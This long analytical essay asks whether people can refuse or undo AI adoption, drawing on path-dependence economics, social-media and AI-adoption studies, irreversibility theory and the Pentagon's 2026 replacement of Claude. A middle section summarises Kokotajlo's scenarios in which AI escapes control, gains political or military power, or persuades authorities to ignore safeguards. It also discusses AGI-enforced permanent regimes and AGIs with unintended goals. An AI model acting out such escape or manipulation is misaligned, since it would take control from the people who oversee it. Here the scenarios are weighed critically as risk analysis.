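Some products, such as telephones, become more valuable to each user as others join. This network effect is weak for chatbots. ChatGPT can help the only user in a village write a letter as well as it helps someone in a city full of users. Other people's use may still improve the product by giving its maker money and experience. If so, people who refuse it miss out on more, but they are no worse off than before.

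Switching costs are the money, time and effort it takes to leave a product. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) compares these costs for companies that build their own software with AI and companies that buy it. A company that builds its own depends on an AI provider, but several providers offer similar systems, and the company can keep its code if it switches. Large software packages are harder to leave, and Klotz expects them to become more so as their makers add AI assistants and personalised features. The argument is theoretical and concerns firms, but it suggests that customers who use AI directly are not firmly tied to any one supplier.

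Being able to switch easily between AI tools is good evidence against lock-in to a company but very little evidence against lock-in to AI, because it doesn't make refusing all of them any easier. Similarly, having thirty makes of car to choose from gets drivers a better price but doesn't help someone who wants to walk to work.

Competition for jobs and grades is a more serious problem for people who refuse AI. Suppose a school has three places on an advanced course, and the third- and fourth-ranked students score 74 and 72. The third student gets the last place. If AI adds five marks to an essay and only the fourth student uses it, she overtakes him with 77. He can use it too and regain his place with 79, but then both are using AI and their order is the same as at the start. The school could prevent this by admitting everyone who scored above 70, because her use of AI would then not affect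 his admission. The pressure therefore depends on how far schools and employers rank people against each other, and switching to another chatbot does not reduce it.

Finally, the alternative can disappear. In the 1970s the social critic Ivan Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for cases where a type of product, rather than a single company's brand, pushes out other ways of meeting a need. His main example was the car. If one company sold every car, people could still walk, but once shops, schools and workplaces have moved to places that only drivers can easily reach, walking is no longer practical, even for people who like it. Illich thought this had happened in Los Angeles.

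Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes a similar case in farming, which the economists Cowan and Gunby studied. Some farmers control pests partly with insects that eat other insects. Chemical spray drifting from neighbouring farms can make this method impossible. A farmer can therefore lose the alternative without buying a pesticide, and can usually get it back only by persuading all the nearby farms to stop spraying.

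AI could push out alternatives in the same way. If most customers accept a chatbot, a bank may decide that the remaining callers don't justify a telephone team, and customers who dislike chatbots will then have nobody to call. It is hard to tell how far this has gone. Few American receptionists use generative AI at work, but a survey of receptionists leaves out those whom software has already replaced. A better measure would be the share of banks, clinics and public offices where a person still answers the phone.

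People who refuse AI therefore have most to fear from ranking and from the loss of alternatives. Schools, employers and service providers partly control both, and could rank people less or keep a human option.

### The keyboard dispute

Even if other people's choices lock someone in, the result may not be bad. Economists have argued about this for decades, mainly over the typewriter keyboard.

In 1985 Paul David, who later compared computers with the electric dynamo, made the keyboard a famous example of lock-in. The standard layout, called QWERTY after its first six letters, dates from 1873, when the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the keys so that his machine would jam less often. According to David, it won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason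 to learn it. When August Dvorak introduced a supposedly much faster layout in the 1930s, hardly anyone switched, although David repeated a claim that a typist who retrained on it would recover the cost within ten days of starting.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. They showed that the experiments supporting Dvorak's keyboard were dubious, and cited other studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert, who largely sides with David, reports a higher estimate of about 10% from the design expert Donald Norman, but accepts that retraining everyone would probably cost more than it gained. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about the typing schools. So QWERTY may have become the standard because of its history, but it isn't a very bad keyboard.

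In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that people often confuse when they say early choices have lasting effects. They illustrated the claims with the rival video formats VHS and Beta.

| Degree of path dependence | What it means | How it would apply to video |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, but does no harm | The two formats were equally good, and chance picked VHS |
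| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Beta later proved better, but buyers had no way to foresee it |
| Third | People could have known of a better option and had a practical way to get it, but didn't | Most buyers preferred Beta, but each wrongly thought that the others wanted VHS |

Liebowitz and Margolis think that the first two are common and that the third is rare, because someone can usually make money by correcting the mistake. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10 units, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. Each newcomer looks only at today's payoffs and picks A, even though after 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19 and B's would have been 31. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first users and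 raise the price later. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology.

Their answer works less well for refusal, because nobody owns life without AI. A company can make money from a search page without AI, as DuckDuckGo may do, but nobody makes money when a person writes a letter unaided. AI has rich sponsors. *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* (2026) points out that the basic versions of many AI tools are free or come built into apps that people already have, such as WhatsApp and Snapchat. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a company that wants to win the market to offer its product free to early users, but here only the companies selling AI can do that.

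A British example also suggests that a visibly bad arrangement can last. Until the middle of the 20th century, British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons, many of them owned by collieries. Puffert cites an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons and matching equipment would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and the law made them either carry the old wagons or compensate the owners. Britain replaced the wagons only after nationalizing both the railways and the mines. Puffert thinks this may count as third-degree path dependence. That depends on whether changing the law earlier would have cost more than it saved, which Scott didn't work out.

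Premise 2 requires only the first degree. Refusing electricity is ruinous even though electricity is very good, and refusing AI could become just as ruinous even if AI turned out well for nearly everyone. So Liebowitz and Margolis could be right about keyboards, and about markets in general, without weakening the premise.

People who say that AI is trapping society in something worse have to argue for one of the stronger degrees of lock-in. If nobody can yet tell how AI will turn out, the danger is second-degree, and adopting AI quickly increases it. David warned that lock-in can come before anyone knows what the different paths are worth. This counts against Vivancos's advice, because a society that adopts AI slowly has longer to find out what it is choosing. People who want to stop AI now because they say they already know it is a mistake are making a third-degree claim. They have to show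 that a better arrangement exists and that there is a practical way to reach it.

### Students who would pay to lose TikTok

Social media offers better evidence of a trap than keyboards do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether people use products they wish didn't exist. In the summer of 2023 they recruited American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, and asked them to put a price on three ways of giving up the platform for four weeks.

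The first price was for leaving while everyone else stayed. The second was for leaving when the researchers had also offered the other participating students at the university money to leave. For the third, the students had to imagine that one of them could decide for everyone whether to keep things as they were or deactivate all participating students' accounts, including their own. They could either ask for money to accept the deactivation or give up money to make it happen.

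The researchers designed the offers so that students did best by answering honestly. A computer set the amount, and a selected student would receive it only if they had been willing to leave for less. Students who asked for more than they really wanted couldn't raise the payment and might lose it. The campus-wide version would go ahead only if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of a university's students. Instagram users put the chance of reaching that threshold at about 45%, so many of them had reason to take the question seriously.

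| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Wants to receive $55 | Wants to receive $47 |
| The student leaves after others have had offers to leave too | Wants to receive $39 | Wants to receive $37 |
| All participating students leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the table, the average student who uses TikTok would lose $55 worth of value by leaving alone but gain $24 worth if everybody left. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore about $79 worse for that student than being on a campus where nobody has it. That difference is due entirely to other people's use of TikTok, which makes it close to a price of refusal. The equivalent figure for Instagram is $53.

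Some 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave, so the average doesn't just reflect a few people with extreme views. When the researchers asked people who wished their platform didn't exist why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average payment for a campus without TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when students who don't use it are included. Students who had already refused TikTok would therefore pay more, on average, than its users to see it go, presumably because refusing hadn't freed them from its effects.

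To check whether the students were simply expressing a dislike of phones or big technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with 272 student users of navigation apps such as Google Maps. These students valued the apps less when everyone would lose them, but on average they still wanted a good deal of money to give them up. So the method doesn't make every popular app look like a trap.

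The amounts are less certain for users in general, because the participants were all students and most were women. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users invited agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Even among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

Bursztyn and colleagues also conclude that companies can raise demand for a product by making life worse for people who don't have it. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from other iPhones in blue and messages from Android phones in green. The colours can make a teenager with an Android phone feel left out without making the iPhone any better.

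### Parents who buy AI and want it banned

In a similar study of AI, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, an overlapping team (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) asked parents how much they would pay for a teenager to have unrestricted AI tools for schoolwork. The version published in August 2026, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, covers about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

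The parents could bid for a three-month subscription to a leading AI service, which BFI's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025) values at $60. They gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the teenagers in their region used AI. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports that the price rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use by other teenagers, or about $11 from the lowest situation to the highest. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, social forces raised what parents would pay by more than 60%. If they measured this from the 20% situation, the average bid was at most about $18 there and $29 at 80%, so even strong social pressure left it well below $60.

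The parents probably didn't infer AI's quality from its popularity, because in follow-up experiments, hearing about other teenagers' use hardly changed how good parents thought AI was. Some parents also received a warning about possible harm. In one experiment, high-school students who had used AI to learn later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. Such warnings lowered parents' opinion of AI and made them more inclined to support a ban in schools, but didn't reduce what they would pay for it.

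People can want a product banned and still buy it without contradicting themselves. A parent may think that all the children would learn more without AI, but also that their own child will fall behind if only the others have it. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this competitive pressure can spread a technology even if most people who adopt it would prefer a collective ban. Their work is the clearest evidence so far that premise 2 applies to AI.

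The study of parents is still weaker evidence than the TikTok result. It measured parents' demand for AI and their support for a ban in schools, but not the price they would put on removing AI from everyone's life. A parent can tick a box in favour of a ban without giving anything up. AI also helps people with things that don't involve anyone else, so the average user might have to be paid to accept its removal. A better test would offer AI users the same three choices as the TikTok users. Researchers could ask separately about homework and private use, since competition matters much more for homework.

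The experiment also measured only how strongly parents feel the pressure, not how much a child loses without AI. If the warning about reasoning scores is right, a teenager who refuses AI might get lower homework marks this year but do better in later exams. The disadvantage parents are trying to avoid may be partly imaginary, but a child whose classmates all hand in better essays will find that hard to believe.

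Parents who allow AI but want a safer version may face similar pressure. *Protective-Design Pre-Emption in Child-Facing Generative AI* cites figures for children whose schools or families had given them a platform designed for children. More than half used other platforms most often, and only 4% named an educational or school AI platform as the one they used most. The paper predicts that children will choose AI platforms partly by what their friends use. If so, network effects could be stronger among children than you would expect from the technology itself.

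### When checking AI's work becomes a handicap

Hila's paper concerns how people use AI rather than whether they do. Anyone who gives work to an AI system has to decide how much of the result to check. Users' habits can range from accepting a conclusion only after working out the reasons independently to accepting whatever comes back unless a mistake is obvious. Hila expects people to move between these habits depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how tiresome they find checking.

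The trouble begins when careful and careless users compete. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone would do better if nobody did. Hila gives only the order of the payoffs, so the numbers here are illustrative. Two consultants who write reports for the same clients might face these payoffs, with the first consultant's given first:

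| | Second consultant checks | Second consultant doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| First consultant checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First consultant doesn't check | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second consultant checks, the first can earn 4 instead of 3 by skipping the checks and producing more reports. If the second doesn't check, the first earns 2 by skipping the checks and only 1 by doing them. Skipping pays better either way, so both skip and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had checked.

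Hila also adapts Arthur's formula to show how this can get worse as more people join in:

U = P(n) / C + r × n

U is what a person gets from handing work to AI without much checking, and n is the number of people who do the same. P is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to get them, and r is the benefit from each fellow user. Quality falls as n grows, because unnoticed errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them, whereas in Arthur's version more users only make an option better.

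If effort is 1 and each fellow user adds a benefit of 0.02, quality might fall from 8 to 6 as the number of users grows from 50 to 200. Each user's payoff still rises, from 8 + 1 = 9 to 6 + 4 = 10, so everyone has a good reason to continue even though the quality of the work falls by a quarter. Hila calls this "sociotechnical lock-in".

The formula doesn't prove that people end up worse off overall. Proving that would require knowing what they would have got by checking, and Hila gives no matching formula for careful users. The formula also has quality falling from the first user, while the text allows it to rise at first and fall only after some threshold. A society below that threshold would have no reason to slow down yet.

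The larger problem is that Hila assumes the most important facts. The order of the payoffs, the types of user and the decline in quality all come from theory and what Hila considers plausible. The paper contains no field data or simulation. It shows that widespread careless use could be sensible for each person and bad for the group, but not that this is happening.

Whether it happens will depend mostly on who is harmed by the mistakes. If a consultant loses a client after every bad report, careful work soon pays better and the dilemma disappears. It persists if clients can't tell good reports from bad ones, or if the harm falls on someone else, as it does with hiring software. Hila accepts that other outcomes are possible. A stubborn minority might keep checking, colleagues who talk openly about how they use AI might agree on standards, and institutions could demand evidence of where a result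 came from. Small groups should find this easier because their members can see who is cutting corners.

Both consultants in the table use AI, but the careful one loses business just by reading the results properly. A consultant who refused AI altogether would probably produce even fewer reports and lose more business, unless clients had learned to distrust the others' work and would pay more for hers.

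## When a change can no longer be undone

The careful consultant and the reluctant TikTok user are both worse off because of other people's choices, but neither is necessarily stuck for good. If every student on a campus agreed to leave TikTok, they could all quit that day. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that once AI has spread, nobody can undo the change. Whether that is true depends on what has changed and who wants to reverse it.

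### Degrees of irreversibility

People often call a change irreversible when it is only expensive or slow to undo. If it is slow to undo, no amount of money would bring the old state back this year. Other changes can be undone only by many people or organisations acting together, and a few cannot be undone by anyone.

| What has changed | How hard it is to undo | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
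| A company has started using an AI product | Costly | Ending the contract, moving the data and retraining staff |
| Workers have lost a skill | Slow | Years of training, with fewer people able to teach |
| A parliament has repealed a law | Impossible for one person, possible for many | Enough votes to pass it again |
| People's values have changed | Possible for many, if they want to | Persuading people who may like the new values better |
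| Engineers have learned how to build AI | Impossible for anyone, in practice | Erasing knowledge from thousands of heads and computers |

Adopting a product can become harder to undo even if the product stays the same. A bank can cancel its chatbot contract as long as customers still expect to reach a person. But once most people have moved to AI, as in Arthur's model, someone who dislikes it may be able to go back to living without it only if many others do too.

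The longer people wait to recover a skill, the longer it takes. Suppose a hospital needs 20 radiologists who can read scans unaided, and each one can train two others in five years. If ten are left, the hospital has enough after five years. If one is left, it has three after five years, nine after ten and 27 after fifteen. If none are left, somebody has to work the skill out again from textbooks and old scans. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among AI's possible harms. It relies on a literature review and six interviews, which illustrate the risk but don't measure it.

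A parliament that abolishes the right to a human reviewer can restore it with another vote, but it can't give back the years lost by people whom software wrongly rejected in the meantime.

Premise 3 is true only if people can't stop using AI, and that doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can uninvent it. Chemists still know how to make leaded petrol, for example, but drivers can no longer buy it for their cars anywhere in the world.

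Changes in values are the hardest to classify as reversible or irreversible. If a generation grows up preferring a chatbot's advice to a friend's, they could still go back to asking friends, but they wouldn't want to. They may consider the change an improvement while their grandparents consider it a loss, and it isn't obvious whose judgement should count.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) explained why permanence should affect a decision. They considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it is worth untouched. Someone who leaves it alone this year can still build next year, but can't bring the wilderness back after building. Leaving it alone therefore has extra value if more information is coming, even for a person who doesn't mind taking risks.

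Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If the country already knows how things will turn out, can reverse the change for free, or will know no more next year, it doesn't have this reason to wait.

Suppose a country is considering letting AI decide all its benefit claims. The change is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80. Waiting a year would reveal which, but would reduce any gain by a tenth.

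| Choice | If AI works well | If it works badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, permanently | +100 | −80 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +90 | 0 | 45 |
| Adopt now, and undo it for 20 if it works badly | +100 | −20 | 40 |

The last row assumes that undoing the change removes all the harm and leaves only the cost of undoing it. An official who asked only whether adopting AI was better than never adopting it would approve the permanent version, since 10 is more than zero. The country would then forgo the 35 points it could gain by waiting. Almost all the benefit of waiting comes from the information. If the country learned nothing during the year, it would face the same gamble with a smaller prize, worth an average of only 5.

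Adopting now with the option to undo is worth 50 minus half the cost of undoing, because the country has to pay that cost half the time. This beats waiting only if undoing costs less than 10. Adopting now can also beat waiting if the country is more confident that AI will work well. The chance of that must be above 89% if adoption is permanent, but only above 67% if the country can undo it for 20.

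This is a problem for Vivancos, whose argument depends on the change being permanent. The harder the change is to undo, the stronger the reason to wait before adopting AI, as long as people learn something in the meantime and can still adopt it later.

Countries that wait to adopt AI may not learn much. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI, a lot of the information comes from using it. One country can wait and watch its neighbours, but if they all wait, none of them finds out how AI handles benefit claims.

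A small trial avoids this problem. The country could use AI for a tenth of its claims, risking a loss of 8 if it works badly. If it works well, the trial brings in 10, and extending it to the other claims a year later brings in 81 (nine-tenths of 90). The average is half of 91 minus half of 8, or 41.5. That is nearly as good as waiting and doesn't require anyone else to go first. This assumes that a small trial reveals as much as a large one, which would be wrong if the worst problems appeared only after the experienced staff had left.

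### When waiting closes options

Waiting is also worth less if rivals might move first during the year and shut the country out, leaving it with nothing. Permanent adoption beats waiting only if the chance of being shut out is above 78%, but adoption that the country can undo for 20 beats waiting once that chance is above 11%. Competition is therefore a good reason to try AI soon, but a much weaker reason to adopt it permanently.

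The result changes if being late is worse than getting nothing. If being shut out would mean a loss of 40 for the country, permanent adoption is better than waiting once the chance of being shut out is above 41%. A government worried about its defences could reasonably think it was in that position, but the retired teacher who doesn't want a chatbot is not, because she can start using one in 2031 about as easily as today.

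Some agreements also have to be made early or not at all. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, compares them in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) to insurance, which has to be bought before the house burns down. In its main example, a deal between the United States and China, each country controls 10 units of resources today and has an even chance of pulling decisively ahead through AI. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1.

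The example assumes that each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally. To each country, the gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). An equal split would give each of them 5,000 units, so both should want the deal while they don't know who will win. A country that is more than about 92% sure of winning will no longer accept an equal split.

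Nobody knows how to enforce such a deal. There is no higher authority to appeal to, and a country that believed it was close to winning would have a strong incentive to break it. Forethought also accepts that, with such high stakes, a rash agreement could do great harm. Still, the example supports part of Vivancos's advice, since people can influence some things only if they act early. But the early step here is a bargain about power, which a country could make without giving its citizens chatbots.

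### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Anyone who decides to wait needs to know when to stop, and faster economic growth may come too late to serve as the signal. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, from December 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts for AI coding are among the earliest, argues that the point of no return could easily come before the world economy speeds up, perhaps years before. He defines that point as the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, though he expects it to be a drawn-out period in practice.

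Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from better AI, but they may require different abilities and follow after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design and test products, build factories and compete with established firms. Seizing power might take less time. So people who expect the two to arrive together have to show that both the abilities and the delays match.

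Kokotajlo suggests several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- AI improves so suddenly at everything important that it escapes control before companies can put it to use.
- An AI system gains political or military power. One brilliant system might manage this even if it cost a million dollars a day to run, whereas replacing ordinary workers requires AI that is cheaper than they are.
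- AI systems with harmful goals persuade the authorities to ignore the people calling for better safeguards, which may be enough for them to win in the end.
- A company or government that dismisses the risks uses its own AI to win that argument.
- Rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves, so the economy hardly benefits from it.
- AI makes persuasion so effective that people can no longer work out together what is true or what to do.
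- Somebody causes a catastrophe with AI, which may be easier than transforming the economy.
- AI speeds up research so much that a dangerous system arrives before last year's useful inventions have reached the market.

Regulation might also keep AI out of most of the economy until it is powerful enough to get round the rules. A later addition to the version posted as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* credits this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI takeover.

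As Kokotajlo says, having many routes makes it more likely that at least one is real. But he gives no probability for any of them, and several depend on AI systems having goals that their makers didn't intend. The list is good evidence that the order of events is uncertain, but weaker evidence that the point of no return will come first.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. He thinks that by then people elsewhere could do little to stop European dominance. But the Industrial Revolution began only around 1760, and world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Someone watching economic growth for a warning would have seen it more than a century too late.

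Critics replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year, enough to double it in 500 years. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied more than 4,000 times, but common estimates of the actual increase are nearer 50 times. So an observer with good figures for the leading countries might have noticed the unusual growth in time. Kokotajlo agreed that those countries are a better guide than the world as a whole, and he came to see the precedent as weaker support than he had first thought. He had warned from the start against relying on it heavily.

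Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so some of the useful ones should speed up growth before any disaster. Kokotajlo replies that growth won't speed up until AI has automated an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30%, and that by then it might well be able to do at least one of the dangerous things too. This seems right, but the 30% is a guess.

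Paul Christiano, who warned in 2026 of a possible takeover within three years, disagreed with Kokotajlo about whether growth would accelerate before the point of no return. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products and so could put each version to use before a much better one replaced it. Kokotajlo still thought the point of no return would probably come first. If Christiano still holds his view, the takeover he warned of would require growth to speed up very soon.

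If AI changes the economy slowly, as some people expect, Kokotajlo's order becomes more likely. If offices take twenty years to reorganise around AI, growth will stay ordinary for most of that time, whatever the most powerful systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI can't gain much power either until people have put it to use in the real world. Economists' forecasts of ordinary growth up to 2030 can't settle whether AI could gain that power before it is widely used.

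Kokotajlo accepted that the stock market value of leading AI companies would be a better sign than output. Revenue, a similar measure, has already surged at those companies without any clear effect on output. That fits his claim that output is a late signal, but it doesn't show how close a point of no return is.

### Could AI make institutions permanent?

Economists use "lock-in" for arrangements like the QWERTY keyboard, which might last a century or two, but some writers on AI use it for something far more lasting. *What is lock in* quotes a definition under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* defines it as the point when some feature of society goes from having a long-run future that people have good reason to be unsure about to having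 far fewer plausible outcomes.

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He accepts that no government or moral code has ever been safe from change, but thinks the causes of change could disappear. Rulers die and their successors want different things, new inventions upset the balance of power, and foreign rivals invade or compete. Advanced AI could weaken each of these causes, for instance by extending lives or by helping one country become so strong that it has no rivals.

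The clearest mechanism is a constitution that AI enforces. In MacAskill's retelling of an argument by Finnveden and his co-authors, a government that dominated the world would build an AGI whose goal was to uphold the constitution. It would give the AGI control over the police and the army, or design all police and military robots to obey it. The government would also store copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody could destroy them all, and reload the original from time to time to check that the working copies still had the same goals.

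A regime could pass the point of no return before the technology for permanent rule exists. If it could secure itself for 10 years, it might use that time to develop the means to hold on for another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea depends heavily on how likely each renewal is to succeed. If the chance is always 90%, the regime has a 59% chance of surviving the first five periods, which total 310 years, and a 35% chance of surviving ten, which total about 10,000 years. It still falls eventually. If the risk of failure instead starts at 10% and halves with each renewal, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Permanence therefore requires the rulers to keep getting better at holding power without ever making a large mistake.

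Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises a longer paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, puts the probability of lasting lock-in this century at or above that of human extinction. That comparison is hard to use without a figure for extinction. Holden Karnofsky also relied on the idea of lasting lock-in in his essays on why this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since worked it out in much more detail, but nobody can test it on a real case.

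The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that "forever" is the wrong word, because even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. The distinction would matter little to anyone living under that power. MacAskill wants the world to have enough central power to pause change and limit competition between values, in order to stop one set of values from taking over too early. Hanson's more practical criticism is that a body strong enough to do that might be tempted to make itself permanent.

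The plan also requires the AGI to keep to its assigned goal for centuries, and nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that reliable. If the builders failed, the constitution might not last, but an AGI with unintended goals could make those goals permanent instead.

Long-term lock-in requires control over force, protection from rivals, an AGI that stays loyal and somebody who wants things to stay the same. Widespread daily use of AI does not guarantee any of these. If every adult in a country talked to a chatbot each morning, but the country still had elections, independent courts, several AI suppliers and a human police force, its citizens might be very dependent on AI but could still change their laws and their government. A small group that controlled an army of loyal robots, however, could entrench its rule even if hardly anyone else in the country used AI.

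Widespread use of AI could still make people easier to control, and the theory of gradual disempowerment holds that people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power. But both claims need evidence beyond the fact that many people use AI. If a survey found that 90% of adults used AI every day, the chance of a permanent regime would be about the same as before. If a government put its whole police force under one AI system, that chance would rise a good deal, even if nobody in the country had ever used ChatGPT.

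## What happens when people and organisations try to give AI up

Nobody can test whether a regime could last for thousands of years, but premise 3 also covers ordinary workplaces, and some of those have tried to remove AI tools they had adopted. The largest documented attempt is the US defence department's removal of Anthropic's models from its systems in 2026.

### The Pentagon drops Claude

Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its model Claude became the first the military approved for classified networks. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that staff used it to write software, search large datasets and help plan operations. Claude was also part of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps the military choose targets.

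The two sides then fell out because the department wanted to use the software for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 a senior official said that cutting the company off was possible but would require "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department and its contractors six months to stop using its products.

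The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through data. Some staff deliberately delayed the switch, and one agency's head of IT planned to do the same in the hope that the dispute would end first. In a few cases, people went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

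The change went faster than Saunders expected. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of it was done, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations. If both men are right, the department missed its six-month deadline by several weeks at most.

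Neither is a neutral witness. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic. Sankar's company gains if customers believe they can change models easily, and *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he credited that ability with driving Palantir's commercial growth. The claim of "no operational impact" is also hard to reconcile with the staff who were using Excel in March. Reviews of the new tools are mixed. Michael said Maven's users preferred the latest ChatGPT, but another official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official attributed part of the gap to the government's platform, which didn't allow users to build agents or connect the AI to their email, so losing Claude can't explain all of it.

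None of this amounted to giving up AI. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups with defence contracts also began replacing Claude with another service. By October the department was using models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, as well as some that anyone can download. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once. Staff on that team therefore had less freedom to refuse AI, whatever happened to Claude.

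The department's experience puts losing a supplier in the "costly" class of irreversibility. But the department had advantages that a hospital or a town council wouldn't have. Several rich companies wanted the contract, the department could speed up its own approvals, and staff who disliked the order obeyed it because, as one official put it, nobody wanted to end their career over Claude. A court case didn't stop the change, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

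Michael thought the real mistake had been to rely on a single model. The Pentagon now keeps several, which should make the next supplier easier to drop but doesn't help the military work without AI.

### Finding the Chinese models

American companies may face a similar job if Congress turns against Chinese AI. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on "open-weight" models from China, which companies can download, adapt and run themselves. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen warned that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

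In the chairmen's foreword, the years and billions refer to earlier Chinese technology, mainly telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. For AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says only that replacement "can take months of work", which is close to what the Pentagon needed.

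The chairmen have a better argument about how hard it is to find the models. Engineers have to climb masts to replace the equipment on them, but they at least know where the masts are. A company can download a model once, retrain it, rename it and sell it inside another product. A hotel chain might buy a booking assistant from a software firm that built it on a second firm's model, which was itself adapted from a Chinese one. The hotel chain might then sincerely tell Congress that it uses no Chinese AI.

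Their estimate is also a forecast. The committees spent seven months studying how and why companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, adopt these models, but adoption doesn't show how hard a model is to remove. The chairmen also point out that Chinese developers are tightening their licences and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company that has already downloaded a model can physically keep running it, which a customer of an online service can't do once the supplier cuts it off.

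The chairmen's first recommendation is to build an American alternative. They want companies to change suppliers, as the Pentagon did, and don't propose that anyone go back to working without AI.

### Companies that took people back

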